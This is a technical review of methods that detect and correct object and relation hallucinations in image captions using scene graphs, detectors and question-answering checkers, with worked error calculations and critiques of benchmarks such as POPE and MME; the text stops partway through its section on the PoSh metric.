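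### When the checker makes the same mistake

A question-answering model has probably learned many of the same associations as the captioning model, such as cups with tables, so it may confirm a cup that the captioning model invented. In the full POPE results, CutPaste&Find accepted 25% of absent objects that usually appear with those in the picture, but only 8% of absent objects chosen because they were common. A checker tested on arbitrary false claims could therefore look much more reliable than it would be on the errors captioning models make.

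CutPaste&Find has some protection against this, because its detector searches for each object before BLIP-2 answers any questions. But when the detector finds nothing, the check relies on BLIP-2 alone to determine whether the object exists, and these are the objects most likely to be invented. The comparison with example pictures may not be independent either, because it uses CLIP, which is also the image encoder in captioning models such as LLaVA. If CLIP's embeddings barely distinguish a cat on a table from a cat under one, both the caption and the check may be wrong.

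Question-answering models also answer "yes" too often. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, PaLI scored three image generators at 80–84%, while people scored them at 59–66%. For the scores to differ that much, PaLI must have accepted at least half of the claims that people rejected. Some of those claims were matters of taste, such as whether a picture was "highly detailed". But paragraph-length descriptions are closer to captions, and on those, the same calculation for one generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, shows that PaLI still accepted at least 40% of the claims that people rejected.

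There are still reasons to expect a separate check to help. *CutPaste&Find* argues that models like BLIP-2 hallucinate less because their answers are short. A direct question about the cup also doesn't have to continue a paragraph that has already mentioned a table. But neither *CutPaste&Find* nor Cho and colleagues measured how often a checker accepts a particular captioning model's false claims, which would show how much the two models' errors overlap.

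A reader that answers the questions from the caption alone can't misperceive the image, but the questions can still introduce bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the regions and helped write the questions for CapProbe, and its captions ranked first. *CapProbe* acknowledges that the questions may favour details Gemini tends to mention, but doesn't test for this using questions written without Gemini.

CaptionQA has a similar problem. GPT-5 helped write and check the questions, and its captions scored highest under the recommended prompt. A question could enter the benchmark without human review only if GPT-5 gave the expected answer, so GPT-5's score of nearly 98% when given the images partly reflects how Yang and colleagues selected the questions.

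## ReLIC-SGG and Synthetic Visual Genome: filling gaps in the image's graph

A graph made by people is more independent evidence than a question-answering model's replies, but it leaves out much of what is true. If the annotators wrote (cat, under, table) but not (table, above, cat), a checker that treats every missing triple as false will flag "a table above a cat" as a hallucination. Three recent projects try to fill such gaps by completing the image graph. (DiscoSG's insertions go into the caption graph, so they change the claims and not the evidence.)

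### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a set of captions contains 100 triples, 90 of them true, and the image graphs record half of the true ones. The checker finds support for 45 true triples and flags the other 45 along with the 10 false ones. Only 10 of the 55 flagged triples, or 18%, are real errors. The captions' measured precision is 45%, although 90% of their triples are true.

If t is the share of the captions' triples that are true, and c is the share of true triples that the graphs record, then:

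Share of alarms that are real = (1 − t) ÷ [(1 − t) + t × (1 − c)]

| True triples recorded | Real alarms, captions 90% true | Real alarms, captions 98% true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 4% |
| 90% | 53% | 17% |
| 99% | 92% | 67% |

Better captions make the problem worse because they contain fewer real errors but trigger as many false alarms, so a graph good enough for checking a weak captioning model may be nearly useless for checking a strong one.

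The calculation assumes that the program matches triples perfectly, that it flags every false triple, and that gaps in the graph are independent of what the caption mentions. Imperfect matching adds false alarms when a true claim is worded differently from the graph. The gaps also depend on what the caption mentions, because annotators and captioning models both favour prominent objects. The graph should therefore support more of the claims in a short caption than the calculation suggests, and fewer of those in a long caption that describes the background. A graph that contains false triples can also support false claims, which matters once a model starts adding triples to it.

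### How much do annotators leave out?

In *Synthetic Visual Genome*, Park, Ma and colleagues (2025) count an average of 35 objects and 21 relations per image in Visual Genome, both higher than the averages Krishna and colleagues reported in 2016. An image with 35 objects has 1,190 ordered pairs, but most of them are of no interest, so the difference between 21 and 1,190 doesn't show how many useful relations are missing.

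Neau (2026), in *RelateAnything*, gives a better idea. RelateAnything is a small model that takes an image and a set of boxes and predicts how the boxed things relate to each other. Neau ran a version of it on PSG, a dataset with 56 types of relation, and sorted the 39,516 relations it predicted:

- 11% matched an annotated triple.
- 11% gave a different relation for a pair that annotators had related.
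- 78% concerned pairs that annotators had not related in either direction.

The model's confidence scores, which Neau calibrated against human judgements of true and false relations, suggest that about 41% of the predictions were true. If so, roughly a third of the predictions without a match were true. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, such as "beside" where the annotators had written "in front of".

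### ReLIC-SGG: treating missing relations as unknown

Scene graph training usually treats annotated triples as true and all others as false. A model trained on a picture with the triple (person, on, skateboard) therefore learns that "standing on" is wrong. ReLIC-SGG (Hosseini and colleagues, April 2026) instead treats the missing relations as unknown and estimates how likely each one is to be true.

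For every ordered pair of objects, the model picks the 15 relation phrases that best fit the image, using embeddings. It then adjusts their scores with a lattice, a network of relation phrases with three kinds of link:

- **Similarity** joins phrases like "resting on" and "supported by", so evidence for one raises the score of the other.
- **Entailment** runs from a specific phrase to a general one, so evidence for "standing on" also supports "on".
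- **Contradiction** joins phrases like "in front of" and "behind", so evidence for one lowers the score of the other.

Embeddings alone can't supply these links, because opposites have similar embeddings. In the text encoder that Neau tested, "above" and "below" had a cosine similarity of 0.95, and "to the left of" and "to the right of" had one of 0.99. Synonyms averaged 0.96. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use templates and manually checked rules for entailment and contradiction.

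The model estimates the probability q that an unannotated relation is true as follows:

q = σ(αs + βc + γg − δn)

Here s is the relation's adjusted score, c is the support from related phrases, g is how well the relation fits the rest of the graph, and n is the conflict with other likely relations. The Greek letters inside the brackets are weights, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Annotated relations always have q = 1. During training, a missing relation counts more as a true example the higher its q is. It counts as a false example only to the extent that q is low, the image fits the phrase poorly and the relation conflicts with others.

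In the cat photograph, the annotated "under" would raise the score of "beneath" and lower that of "on" if the lattice contained those links. A caption checker could use the same links to separate claims that contradict the graph, such as (cat, on, table), from claims that are only missing from it. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this on captions. The links also apply only within one ordered pair, so they can't be used to infer (table, above, cat) from (cat, under, table). If the detector misses a cup that is in the image, completing the relations won't add it to the graph.

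The researchers tested completion directly by manually verifying some confident predictions that were missing from the annotations. ReLIC-SGG recovered 45.7% of the verified relations, compared with 34.2% for VL-IRM, the best earlier system. On relation types held out of training, its recall among the top 50 guesses, averaged over types, was 18.3%, and VL-IRM's was 12.8%.

These results show that the model finds more missing relations, but they don't show how many false ones it adds. A graph containing every possible triple would recover 100% of the verified relations. The paper reports a redundancy rate of 9.3%, which covers duplicate and contradictory predictions but leaves out false relations that are neither.

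Some of the comparisons are also hard to interpret. The paper says that its baseline figures for the standard Visual Genome test "follow the typical reported range" in earlier work. Across two of its tables, a system with the lattice but no completion and one whose lattice has only similarity links have identical scores on all five measures the tables share, so it's unclear how much the entailment and contradiction links contribute.

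### Synthetic Visual Genome: proposing, filtering and editing

Park and colleagues built Synthetic Visual Genome by using a vision-language model to complete scene graphs. They started with 33,000 COCO images that already had many human annotations, because they found that GPT-4 made blatant mistakes when it wrote graphs from scratch.

GPT-4V received the human annotations and listed relations for at least five objects in each image. The prompt asked for at least ten relations per object, going beyond the existing descriptions if necessary. That should fill many gaps, but it also encourages invention. Park and colleagues therefore filtered the relations in two ways:

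1. For 22 common spatial phrases, a program checked whether the positions of the boxes allowed the relation.
2. For the other relations, LLaVA and Qwen-VL each answered whether the relation correctly described the image. A "no" from either model removed it.

The filters removed 41% of the relations, reducing them from 1,457,849 to 855,573. That still left about five relations per subject, compared with 1.5 in Visual Genome's annotations of COCO images.

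The researchers then trained a model called ROBIN on this data and used it to draft graphs for another 113,000 images. GPT-4o edited the drafts, removing relations that looked wrong and adding missing ones. The full collection has 5.6 million relations.

Park and colleagues tested the question-answering filter on 600 relations that one of them had labelled by hand. Of the relations it kept, 82% were true. Filters that performed at chance level had a precision of 71%, so about 71% of the sample must have been true. The filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false relations) was 62%. Together, these figures imply that it kept roughly half of the true relations and more than a quarter of the false ones.

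The spatial rules have a worse problem for caption checking. The rule for "on" accepts a relation if the first object's centre is higher than the second's or if their boxes overlap. A box around a table normally includes the space between its legs, so it would overlap the box around a cat sitting under the table. The rule would then accept the caption's false claim, (cat, on, table).

Park and colleagues report that the rules were 95.1% accurate on 102,233 relations from Visual Genome, all of which they assumed were true. The test therefore measured only how often the rules accept true relations, and a rule that accepted everything would score 100%.

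Filtering made the data more useful for training. On What's Up, which tests object positions in controlled photographs, a model trained on the filtered relations scored 76.7%, compared with 67.0% for one trained on the unfiltered relations. Training on GPT-4o's edited graphs raised the average score on several relation tests by 2.2%, while training on ROBIN's unedited graphs raised it by only 0.5%. However, no one checked a sample of the edits by hand, so we don't know directly how many of the added relations were false. A model can still learn from relations that are mostly right, but when an image graph is used to check a caption, a single false relation can hide an error.

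### Hallucinate, Ground, Repeat: guessing from object names

In *Hallucinate, Ground, Repeat* (Vellamcheti, Kundu and Aakur, 2025), GPT-4o suggests relations without seeing the image. It receives only the names of the objects, without their positions or numbers, and suggests up to five relations for each pair that would fit a realistic scene, with confidence scores. A visual model then learns to predict these relations from the image, a step the researchers call grounding.

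Next, the visual model predicts relations for all the training images. Predictions with confidence above 0.8 join the training data if they use one of 29 familiar relation types, and the model trains again. This repeats until no new predictions qualify, usually within three rounds.

The original guesses stay in the training data even if the image doesn't support them. Filtering happens only when the trained model chooses one relation per pair for the final graph. That model also receives the object names, which were all GPT-4o used to make its guesses, so in principle it could reproduce those guesses without using the image.

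The table shows recall among the top 50 predictions, averaged over relation types. Unseen types are the 21 left out of the refinement step, and mixed images contain both seen and unseen types. In the last column, the system was given the correct boxes but had to name the objects.

| Method | Seen types | Unseen types | Mixed images | Unseen types, objects not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's guesses alone | 12.4 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
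| Visual model trained on the guesses | 14.6 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Same method with repeated refinement | 14.4 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 5.1 |

Training a visual model on the guesses usually helped, so the image probably contributed something. The repetition made little difference when the system knew the object names, and when it didn't, recall on unseen types fell below that of GPT-4o's guesses alone. The scores for unseen types are noisy, though, because that test has only 361 triples.

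Vellamcheti and colleagues mark some predictions in their example graphs as visually wrong, but they don't count such errors across the test set, so their scores don't measure how many false relations grounding removed.

### When the graph repeats the caption's mistake

A completion model, like a question-answering model, may share the captioning model's associations. If it wrongly adds (cat, on, table) to the image graph, the checker will accept the same false claim in the caption.

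Suppose completion raises the graphs' coverage of true triples from 50% to 90%, but also adds three of the ten false triples in the earlier example. The number of alarms falls from 55 to 16, and the share that point to real errors rises from 18% to 44%. A reviewer has far fewer alarms to check, but will miss three of the ten errors because they no longer raise alarms.

The number of caption errors that completion hides depends on both how many false triples it adds and how often the captioning model makes the same mistakes. If 18% of the added triples are false but none appears in a caption, they hide no errors. But a completion model that makes few mistakes could still hide a large share of the caption's errors if those mistakes are ones that captioning models commonly make too.

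Neau provides evidence that scene graph models rely on such associations. For each pair of object labels, Neau recorded the relation that OvSGTR, another scene graph model, predicted most often. These recorded relations matched 88–90% of OvSGTR's predictions on other images, depending on the version. If OvSGTR usually predicts "on" for a cat and a table, it will probably predict "on" even when the cat is under the table. Correcting a caption with a predicted graph, such as one from RelTR, would carry the same risk.

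Grounding should reduce this risk by requiring evidence from the picture. RelateAnything, for example, never receives object labels as input. When Neau gave it features from the wrong image, its accuracy fell by 44–68%, so it depends heavily on the image. But a table of its usual outputs reproduced about 69% of its predictions. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since people usually wear clothes and cups often stand on tables.

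How well grounding works also depends on the checker. Synthetic Visual Genome uses LLaVA as one of its filters. If LLaVA also wrote the caption, it might accept the same false relation it wrote there, although Qwen-VL could still reject it. ReLIC-SGG compares relations with the image but also scores them on how well they fit the rest of the graph, which could favour a typical relation over the one in the picture.

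None of the three completion papers measures how often completion adds a captioning model's false claim to the image's graph. The closest figure is Park and colleagues' 82% precision, which comes from relations that GPT-4V proposed, not caption errors.

### Why recall can mislead

Researchers usually judge predicted graphs by recall, as Xiao and colleagues did, but recall doesn't directly penalize false relations. If 10 of a system's 50 predicted relations match the annotations, its recall is the same whether the other 40 are false or are true relations that the annotators missed.

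A model can also raise its recall by guessing the usual relation. Neau compared RelateAnything with a table that lists the most common relation for each pair of object categories. Looking up a relation in the table required the correct categories but not the image. Each method gave a relation for every annotated pair, and the figures are the percentage that were correct.

| Test set | Table, all relations | RelateAnything, all relations | Table, average over types | RelateAnything, average over types |
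|---|---|---|---|---|
| VG150 | 68.4 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 35.1 |
| PSG | 50.9 | 43.3 | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| IndoorVG | 67.9 | 57.3 | 29.8 | 38.4 |

The table scores higher on standard recall, which counts every relation equally, because a few common relations such as "on" dominate the total. RelateAnything scores higher when recall is averaged over relation types, so that rare types count as much as common ones. This average gives a better idea of whether a model can recognize unusual relations, but it still doesn't penalize false ones.

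Penalizing false relations requires examples that people have checked and found false. The Haystack test set has 23,174 relations that annotators marked as false, along with 2,870 true ones. Neau used it to score RelateAnything's predictions by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks true relations above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The same predictions scored 0.56 with the annotators' labels but 0.035 when every unlabelled relation counted as false.

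Haystack is one of six tests in Neau's benchmark, OV-SGG-Bench. The others cover recall on unfamiliar datasets, an open vocabulary, graphs built from detected objects, graph quality judged by a vision-language model, and spatial relations. RelateAnything scored 40.1 overall and OvSGTR scored 11.8, but Neau designed both RelateAnything and the benchmark.

Two of the tests are relevant to checking captions. In one, the judge assessed single relations from each model's ten most confident pairs per image. It accepted 42% of RelateAnything's relations and 44% of OvSGTR's. The judge also wrongly accepted about 20% of relations that Neau had deliberately corrupted. But if its verdicts are even roughly right, more than half of the relations in these graphs were false, and neither model's graphs would be safe evidence against a caption.

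The other test, SpatialSense, contains spatial claims that people chose for their difficulty, half true and half false. RelateAnything classified 62.5% correctly and OvSGTR 59.0%, while an earlier baseline that used only the objects' boxes, without the image, reached 68.8%. Spatial claims like (cat, on, table) are therefore among those that a predicted graph checks least reliably.

### Counting false additions

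*RelWitness* (2026), which deals with 3D scenes, proposes a way to measure errors in completion. Annotators label each prediction supported, unsupported, ambiguous or not observable, using the images and the objects' 3D shapes, without knowing which system made the prediction. A missing relation counts as verified only if at least two annotators call it supported. The hallucination rate is the share of confident predictions that annotators judge unsupported.

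Applying this to ReLIC-SGG or Synthetic Visual Genome would show how many false relations completion adds. For caption checking, it also matters whether captions contain the same false relations. To test this, researchers could take captions in which people have marked the errors, complete the image graphs without using the captions, and count how many marked errors the added relations support.

In the meantime, a checker can label the source of every triple in the image graph. If only a machine-added triple supports a claim, the checker can mark the claim as unresolved instead of true. For the cat photograph, if the only support is an added (cat, on, table), the checker would send the claim back for another look at the picture.

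## RelCheck and HalCECE: correcting the caption from the graph

After finding a false claim, a program can look for the smallest set of edits that makes the caption graph fit the image graph, then change the caption to match. Each edit replaces, deletes or inserts an element.

With a correct image graph, "A grey cat holding a red hat sits on a table beside a cup" needs five edits:

| Edit | Caption graph | Becomes |
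|---|---|---|
| Delete | cup | – |
| Delete | (cat, beside, cup) | – |
| Replace | (hat, red) | (hat, white) |
| Replace | (cat, holding, hat) | (cat, wearing, hat) |
| Replace | (cat, on, table) | (cat, under, table) |

The repaired caption is "A grey cat wearing a white hat sits under a table." Four edits are enough if deleting the cup also removes its triple. A program that could only delete and insert would need eight edits.

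A plain count gives every replacement the same weight. Changing "ship" to "cat" counts the same as changing "kitten" to "cat", although the first corrects a much worse mistake.

### HalCECE: a price for each edit

*HalCECE* (Lymperaiou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) weights each edit to a caption using WordNet, which arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy from specific words up to "entity". The weight for replacing one object with another is the length of the shortest path between them. The weight for deleting an object is the length of its path to "entity". The program pairs the caption's objects with the image's so that the total weight is as low as possible. Insertions don't count towards the final total, because a caption may leave things out on purpose, but the program lists them as suggestions.

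For relations, the program compares whole triples and looks for the graph edit distance:

Graph edit distance = lowest total price of any series of edits that turns the caption graph into the image graph

An exact search takes too long on large graphs, so the researchers use a faster approximation. In one of their examples, a caption describes a dog on a man's lap, but the photograph shows a laptop there and the dog next to him. The program suggests replacing (dog, on, lap) with (laptop, on, lap) and adding (dog, next to, man), but it doesn't rewrite the caption.

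HalCECE counts an object as hallucinated if it deletes the object, replaces it or finds it too specific, as when a caption has "girl" and the annotation has "woman". A vaguer word, such as "food" for a pizza, is not an error. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated objects divided by all objects in the caption. Relations have a similar rate, without the "too specific" category. The cat caption would have an object rate of 1/4 and a relation rate of 3/3. HalCECE doesn't check attributes, so it would miss the wrong colour.

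Lymperaiou and colleagues tested 15 captioning set-ups on about 2,170 COCO images with Visual Genome annotations. These are some of the averages, with all columns after the first in percent:

| Captions by | Objects per caption | Deleted | Replaced | Too specific | All object errors | Relation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiT-large | 1.7 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 2.4 | 25.4 | 50.6 |
| GiT-large, trained on COCO captions | 3.2 | 4.4 | 27.1 | 2.5 | 33.9 | 79.1 |
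| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 26.8 | 2.8 | 33.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 10 words | 3.4 | 7.1 | 34.6 | 5.4 | 47.2 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20–30 words | 6.9 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 2.5 | 58.9 | 90.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 20–30 words | 7.1 | 17.3 | 44.3 | 2.7 | 64.3 | 90.6 |

Sonnet's relation rate of nine in ten probably overstates how many of its relations were false, partly because editing an object also removes the relations attached to it. If 58.9% of objects need an edit, and edits fall on objects independently, only 17% of relations have both objects unedited, so object edits alone could produce a relation rate of 83%. Gaps in the annotations probably account for much of the rest, since the image graph often has no link between objects that a caption connects.

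Measuring edits by path length also favours replacement. Most objects in captions are specific, so the path to a similar object is usually shorter than the path to "entity". Suppose the cat photograph also contained a bottle that the caption didn't mention. The shortest edit to the list of objects would turn the cup into the bottle, even if the captioning model had never confused the two. Visual Genome images have dozens of objects and these captions have two to seven, so there is nearly always an unmentioned object to pair with an invented one. The high numbers in the "replaced" column are therefore weak evidence that models mistake one object for another.

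Lymperaiou and colleagues conclude that larger models don't necessarily hallucinate less. They suggest that Claude did worse because it wasn't trained specifically on COCO-style captions. But a model without that training may also choose different words from the annotators. If the annotation had only "cat", a caption that correctly said "tabby" would count as too specific. No one checked the labels by hand, so we can't separate false claims from differences in wording. The researchers also found almost no correlation between their hallucination rates and word-overlap metrics, which they take as evidence that those metrics miss hallucinations. But errors in HalCECE's own rates could explain some of the low correlation, and there are no human labels to rule that out.

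### An earlier method that suggests corrections

HalCECE takes its corrections from a human-made graph. Without one, a program has to find the right label by examining the picture. Thauvin and Herbin's *Knowledge Informed Sequential Scene Graph Verification Using VQA* (2023) does this one element at a time, using visual question answering (VQA).

1. **Select.** The program picks an element of the graph, such as the relation in (cat, on, table).
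2. **Suggest.** It looks up the labels that most often fill that position in annotated graphs. For a cat and a table, these might be "on", "under" and "near".
3. **Ask.** The question-answering model ViLT receives a yes/no question about each suggestion, such as "Is there a cat under table?"
4. **Score.** The program combines ViLT's confidence with the label's frequency, then moves on to another element. It can come back to the same element later.

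To test this, the researchers changed one label at random in each of a set of Visual Genome graphs. The first three columns give the percentage of changed elements whose true label was among the program's top three suggestions. The last column gives the same percentage for elements whose labels were already correct.

| Method | Objects | Relations | All changed elements | Unchanged elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
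| Learned order of questions | 32.3 | 84.0 | 58.2 | 99.2 |
| Fixed order of questions | 35.9 | 81.3 | 58.7 | 96.1 |
| ECE, a caption editor | 16.7 | 48.1 | 32.6 | 100 |

Wrong objects were much harder to correct than wrong relations. The question "Is there a hat?" gets a "yes" if there is a hat anywhere in the picture, even if the object being corrected is actually a shoe. When the program tested every possible label instead of only the most likely ones, the correction rate for objects fell from 32.3% to 5%. Using label frequencies therefore helps, but it also favours common answers.

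Thauvin and Herbin also used their method to correct graphs that a scene graph model had predicted. Even with the correct object boxes, fewer than half of the predicted labels were right, and each graph had 6.24 wrong labels on average. Although many of these were synonyms of the right label, Thauvin and Herbin warn that comparing a graph with such a model's output "may not be a good idea". RelCheck uses a predicted graph as only one of several sources.

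### From Woodpecker to RelCheck

RelCheck extends *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-3.5 to list the main objects in a text and write questions about them. Grounding DINO finds and counts the objects, and BLIP-2 answers the other questions. A program turns the answers into short statements, such as "There is no cup", and GPT-3.5 edits the text to agree with them, changing as little as possible.

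Woodpecker's evidence can include relations between objects, although Patil and colleagues describe it as having none. Its questions can ask whether one object is to the right of another, and Yin and colleagues give "The cat is lying next to the dog" as an example of a statement. However, the evidence about positions was weak. On the benchmark MME, correction raised LLaVA's colour score from 78.3 to 155.0, but its position score only from 53.3 to 55.0. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 was poor at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 couldn't work them out from box coordinates.

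RelCheck adds two sources of evidence. The first is RelTR (Cong, Yang and Rosenhahn, 2022), a scene graph model that predicts a fixed number of whole triples directly from the image rather than labelling every pair of detected objects. RelTR uses 50 types of relation, and RelCheck keeps up to 20 of its triples with a confidence of at least 0.30. In Cong and colleagues' tests, RelTR's top 50 predictions included only 27.5% of the annotated relations.

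The second is geometry. RelCheck compares the centres of Grounding DINO's boxes, with x and y measured from the top left corner as fractions of the image's width and height:

A is left of B if x of A < x of B − 0.08

A is above B if y of A < y of B − 0.08

The margin of 0.08 prevents a verdict when two objects are nearly level.

A language model, GPT-5.4, then edits the text. Its prompt ranks the evidence:

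1. Object counts from the detector are highly reliable when there are few objects.
2. Answers about attributes are reliable if the detector found the right object.
3. RelTR's triples are reliable for the relations they contain, but a missing triple proves nothing.
4. Geometry is reliable for left, right, above and below when the objects are well separated.

The model must ignore geometry for "in front of" and "behind", because two-dimensional bounding boxes contain no depth. It must also ignore geometry for "on" and "under" when geometry is the only evidence against the claim. For each edit, the model records which source prompted the change and how confident it is.

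In the cat photograph, the detector should find no cup, and a question about the hat should return "white". RelTR could supply (cat, wearing, hat), as it did with 0.82 confidence in a similar example from Patil and colleagues. The word "under" would have to come from RelTR or the question-answering model. Because RelCheck treats a box inside another as evidence of "on" or "inside", geometry could lead it to make the same mistake about the cat and the table as Synthetic Visual Genome's rule for "on".

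### A limit on the size of the edit

RelCheck rejects a correction and returns the original text if the correction changes fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters, counting each insertion, deletion or substitution as one change. The upper limit is meant to stop the language model from rewriting the whole text and adding new errors.

The full repair of the cat caption changes about 26 characters, so it would pass. But the upper limit applies to all the edits in a response combined. A description of nine or ten sentences with two or three times as many errors would exceed it, and RelCheck would return the description uncorrected. The captions with the most errors are therefore the most likely to keep them. Because of the lower limit, RelCheck would also reject changing "on" to "in" (one character) or "man" to "woman" (two characters) if that were the only correction.

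Neither limit matters much for the short answers used to test RelCheck. Longer captions would need a separate limit for each sentence or claim.

### Seven more right answers on MME

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, wrote all of their benchmark's questions and answers by hand, to avoid reusing public data that models might have seen in training. RelCheck's main test uses four of the subtasks. Each has 30 images with two yes/no questions per image, and the score combines two measures:

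Score = 100 × (share of questions right + share of images with both questions right)

The maximum is 200. The captioning model was LLaVA v1 13B, and the baseline was the researchers' own version of Woodpecker with newer language models.

| Subtask | LLaVA alone | Woodpecker-style baseline | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 130.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 |
| Count | 58.3 | 146.7 | 146.7 |
| Position | 50.0 | 103.3 | 135.0 |
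| Colour | 55.0 | 150.0 | 153.3 |
| Total | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

LLaVA alone got half of the position questions right but never both questions about the same image, so it must have given the same answer to both every time. The tie on count makes sense because neither triples nor geometry includes the number of objects.

RelCheck's gain over the baseline looks much smaller in correct answers than in points. RelCheck got 45 of the 60 position questions right, and the baseline got 40. Those five extra correct answers raised its score by 31.7 points because RelCheck also got both questions right for seven more images. Over all four subtasks, RelCheck got 200 of 240 questions right, and the baseline got 193.

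The two systems disagreed on 35 questions, of which RelCheck got 21 right and the baseline 14. If both systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The split on position questions alone was 13 to 8, which is no more conclusive.

Patil and colleagues report a significant result (p = 0.025) for a different comparison, between the full system and a version with the same language model but without triples or geometry. They tested the sources of evidence in stages:

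| Version | Position | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker-style baseline | 103.3 | 585.0 |
| Better language model, same evidence | 105.0 | 580.0 |
| With geometry | 121.7 | 618.3 |
| With geometry and triples | 135.0 | 630.0 |

Adding geometry raised the position score by 16.7 points, and adding triples raised it by another 13.3. The better language model added almost nothing, which supports the researchers' view that the gains came from the evidence. A 16.7-point gain can come from as few as four answers, though.

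Adding geometry raised the total by 38.3 points, but 21.7 of those came from existence and colour questions, where geometry produced evidence for only one of 60 and four of 60 questions respectively. Since one corrected answer is worth at most five points, geometry would have had to correct all five answers to explain that gain. Yet knowing whether something is on the left or right doesn't show whether it exists or what colour it is. Variation between runs of the language model seems a likelier explanation, and it could also account for some of the gain on position.

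In all eight position questions where the baseline did better, geometry gave the correct relation, but the language model followed conflicting evidence. This may be partly because the ranking puts geometry last even for left and right, which are the only positions MME tests and probably the ones geometry determines most reliably. A separate ranking for each kind of claim might work better.

LLaVA v1 was also unusually easy to improve. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) report scores totalling 631.6 for the later LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same four subtasks, without correction. The test set-ups may differ, but the newer, smaller model apparently did as well on its own as the old one did with RelCheck. Its position score of 123.3 still left room for improvement, but the researchers haven't tested whether RelCheck would help.

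### What happens to real objects

On POPE, whose yes/no questions ask whether an object is present, RelCheck raised LLaVA's accuracy on the hardest set from 62.2% to 81.4%, compared with 80.4% for the baseline. LLaVA had been answering "yes" to 86% of these questions, and correction removed many of the false "yes" answers.

The correction also removed objects that really were in the pictures. Recall fell from 98.2% to 79.6%, so the corrected answers wrongly denied about a fifth of them. These new errors matter even though LLaVA's original recall was high in large part because it tended to answer "yes".

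The detector is probably the cause. Yin and colleagues corrected the answers of four models whose recall on POPE ranged from 35% to 97%, and after correction the range was 76% to 81%. The final answers evidently depended more on what Grounding DINO could detect than on the model being corrected. CutPaste&Find, which uses the same detector but also uses BLIP-2 when the detector finds nothing, had a recall of 87%.

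The damage could be worse in captions, because most objects in a good caption are real. Suppose a long caption names 19 real objects and an invented one. At RelCheck's error rates on the hardest POPE questions, a program that deleted every object it couldn't confirm would probably remove the invented object, but also about four real ones. It may remove fewer real objects in practice, since captions tend to mention prominent objects that are easy to detect.

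No one asked people to rate RelCheck's corrected captions, so it isn't clear whether readers would prefer them. In the paper's street-scene example, RelCheck changed people "walking down the street" to people "sitting at a café's sidewalk". Patil and colleagues present this as an error that only the triples could expose, but the question-answering model had already described the people as sitting at a café. Yin and colleagues used ten prompts to test descriptions, and had GPT-4V rate them before and after Woodpecker corrected them. LLaVA's rating rose from 7.1 to 7.8 out of 10 for accuracy and from 7.1 to 8.6 for detail. They attribute the gain in detail to the box coordinates that Woodpecker adds to the text.

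### Was RelCheck the first?

Patil and colleagues write that no earlier system for correcting finished text had used a scene graph model's output as evidence about relations. The most similar system is probably the one in *Combating Multimodal LLM Hallucination via Bottom-Up Holistic Reasoning* (Wu, Fei and colleagues, AAAI 2025). There, a vision-language model drafts a scene graph of the parts of the image relevant to a question. Grounding DINO checks the objects and attributes, and BLIP checks each relation by comparing the triple with the region around both objects. The program deletes any object that Grounding DINO can't find. The vision-language model then answers the question using the checked graph.

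This raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 14.5 to 29.0 on misleadingly worded questions about position. But the model drafts the graph itself, and the checking happens before it answers, so there is no finished text to correct. RelCheck's claim still holds after this comparison, but only in its narrow form, because using scene graphs against relation hallucinations and suggesting corrections to a graph had both been done before 2026.

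### When to delete and when to replace

Replacing a claim in a caption requires more evidence than deleting it, because there must be evidence that the new claim is true as well as evidence that the old one is false. Evidence against the old claim often doesn't show what should replace it. If the detector finds no cup, that is a reason to delete the cup from the caption, but not to put a bottle in its place.

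Suppose a false claim does k times as much harm as a true claim does good. If r is the probability that the replacement is true, replacing is better than deleting when:

r > k ÷ (k + 1)

If a false replacement does as much harm as a true one does good, the replacement needs to be more likely true than false. If a false one does four times as much harm, the replacement needs to be at least 80% likely to be true. In Thauvin and Herbin's test, the true object was among the top three suggestions only about a third of the time, so the top suggestion would fall short of both thresholds. The true relation was among the top three 84% of the time at best, but that doesn't show how often the top suggestion was right.

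Replacing a relation is safest when there are few alternatives. If two objects are well separated horizontally and one is not on the left, it is on the right, so MME's position questions are a favourable test for RelCheck. Ruling out "holding" leaves many more possibilities, including "wearing", "sniffing" and "sitting on". A vaguer wording can then be better than either option. For example, "a grey cat with a hat" keeps the hat without specifying what the cat is doing with it.

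Deleting a claim is safe only if the claim is false, and the POPE results show how often a single detector gets this wrong. Lim and colleagues therefore require two models to agree before they label a claim false. They check objects with two detectors first and consult two vision-language models if the detectors disagree. They check attributes and relations only for objects they have confirmed. The model that wrote the description then removes or replaces the false claims. This reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 50.4% to 25.4% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but only from 51.4% to 40.2% for the 7B model.

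They also trained the models to prefer repaired descriptions to the originals. For the 7B model, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell to 12.2%. On another benchmark, AMBER, the model's descriptions mentioned 40.8% of the annotated objects, down from 50.5%, even though the repairs included a step to add missing details.

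## PoSh: using the graph as a checklist for a language-model judge

RelCheck gives a language model triples as evidence and lets it decide which claims to change. A graph can also serve as a checklist for the model. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) presents a metric that uses a graph this way for descriptions of 10 to 20 sentences. The metric breaks a description and a human-written reference into graph elements, then uses a language model to look for each element in the other text. A strong model could also grade a description directly, so PoSh has to do better than that to justify the extra work.

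### A question for every element

PoSh has three steps.

1. **Extract.** A dependency parser finds the objects, attributes and relations in every sentence of both texts. A coreference model then merges repeated mentions of the same object. Each element keeps a link to the words it came from.
2. **Ask.** A program turns each element into a question, and the open language model Qwen3-14B answers it from the other text. The answer is a score from 1 (absent) to 5 (explicit and unambiguous).
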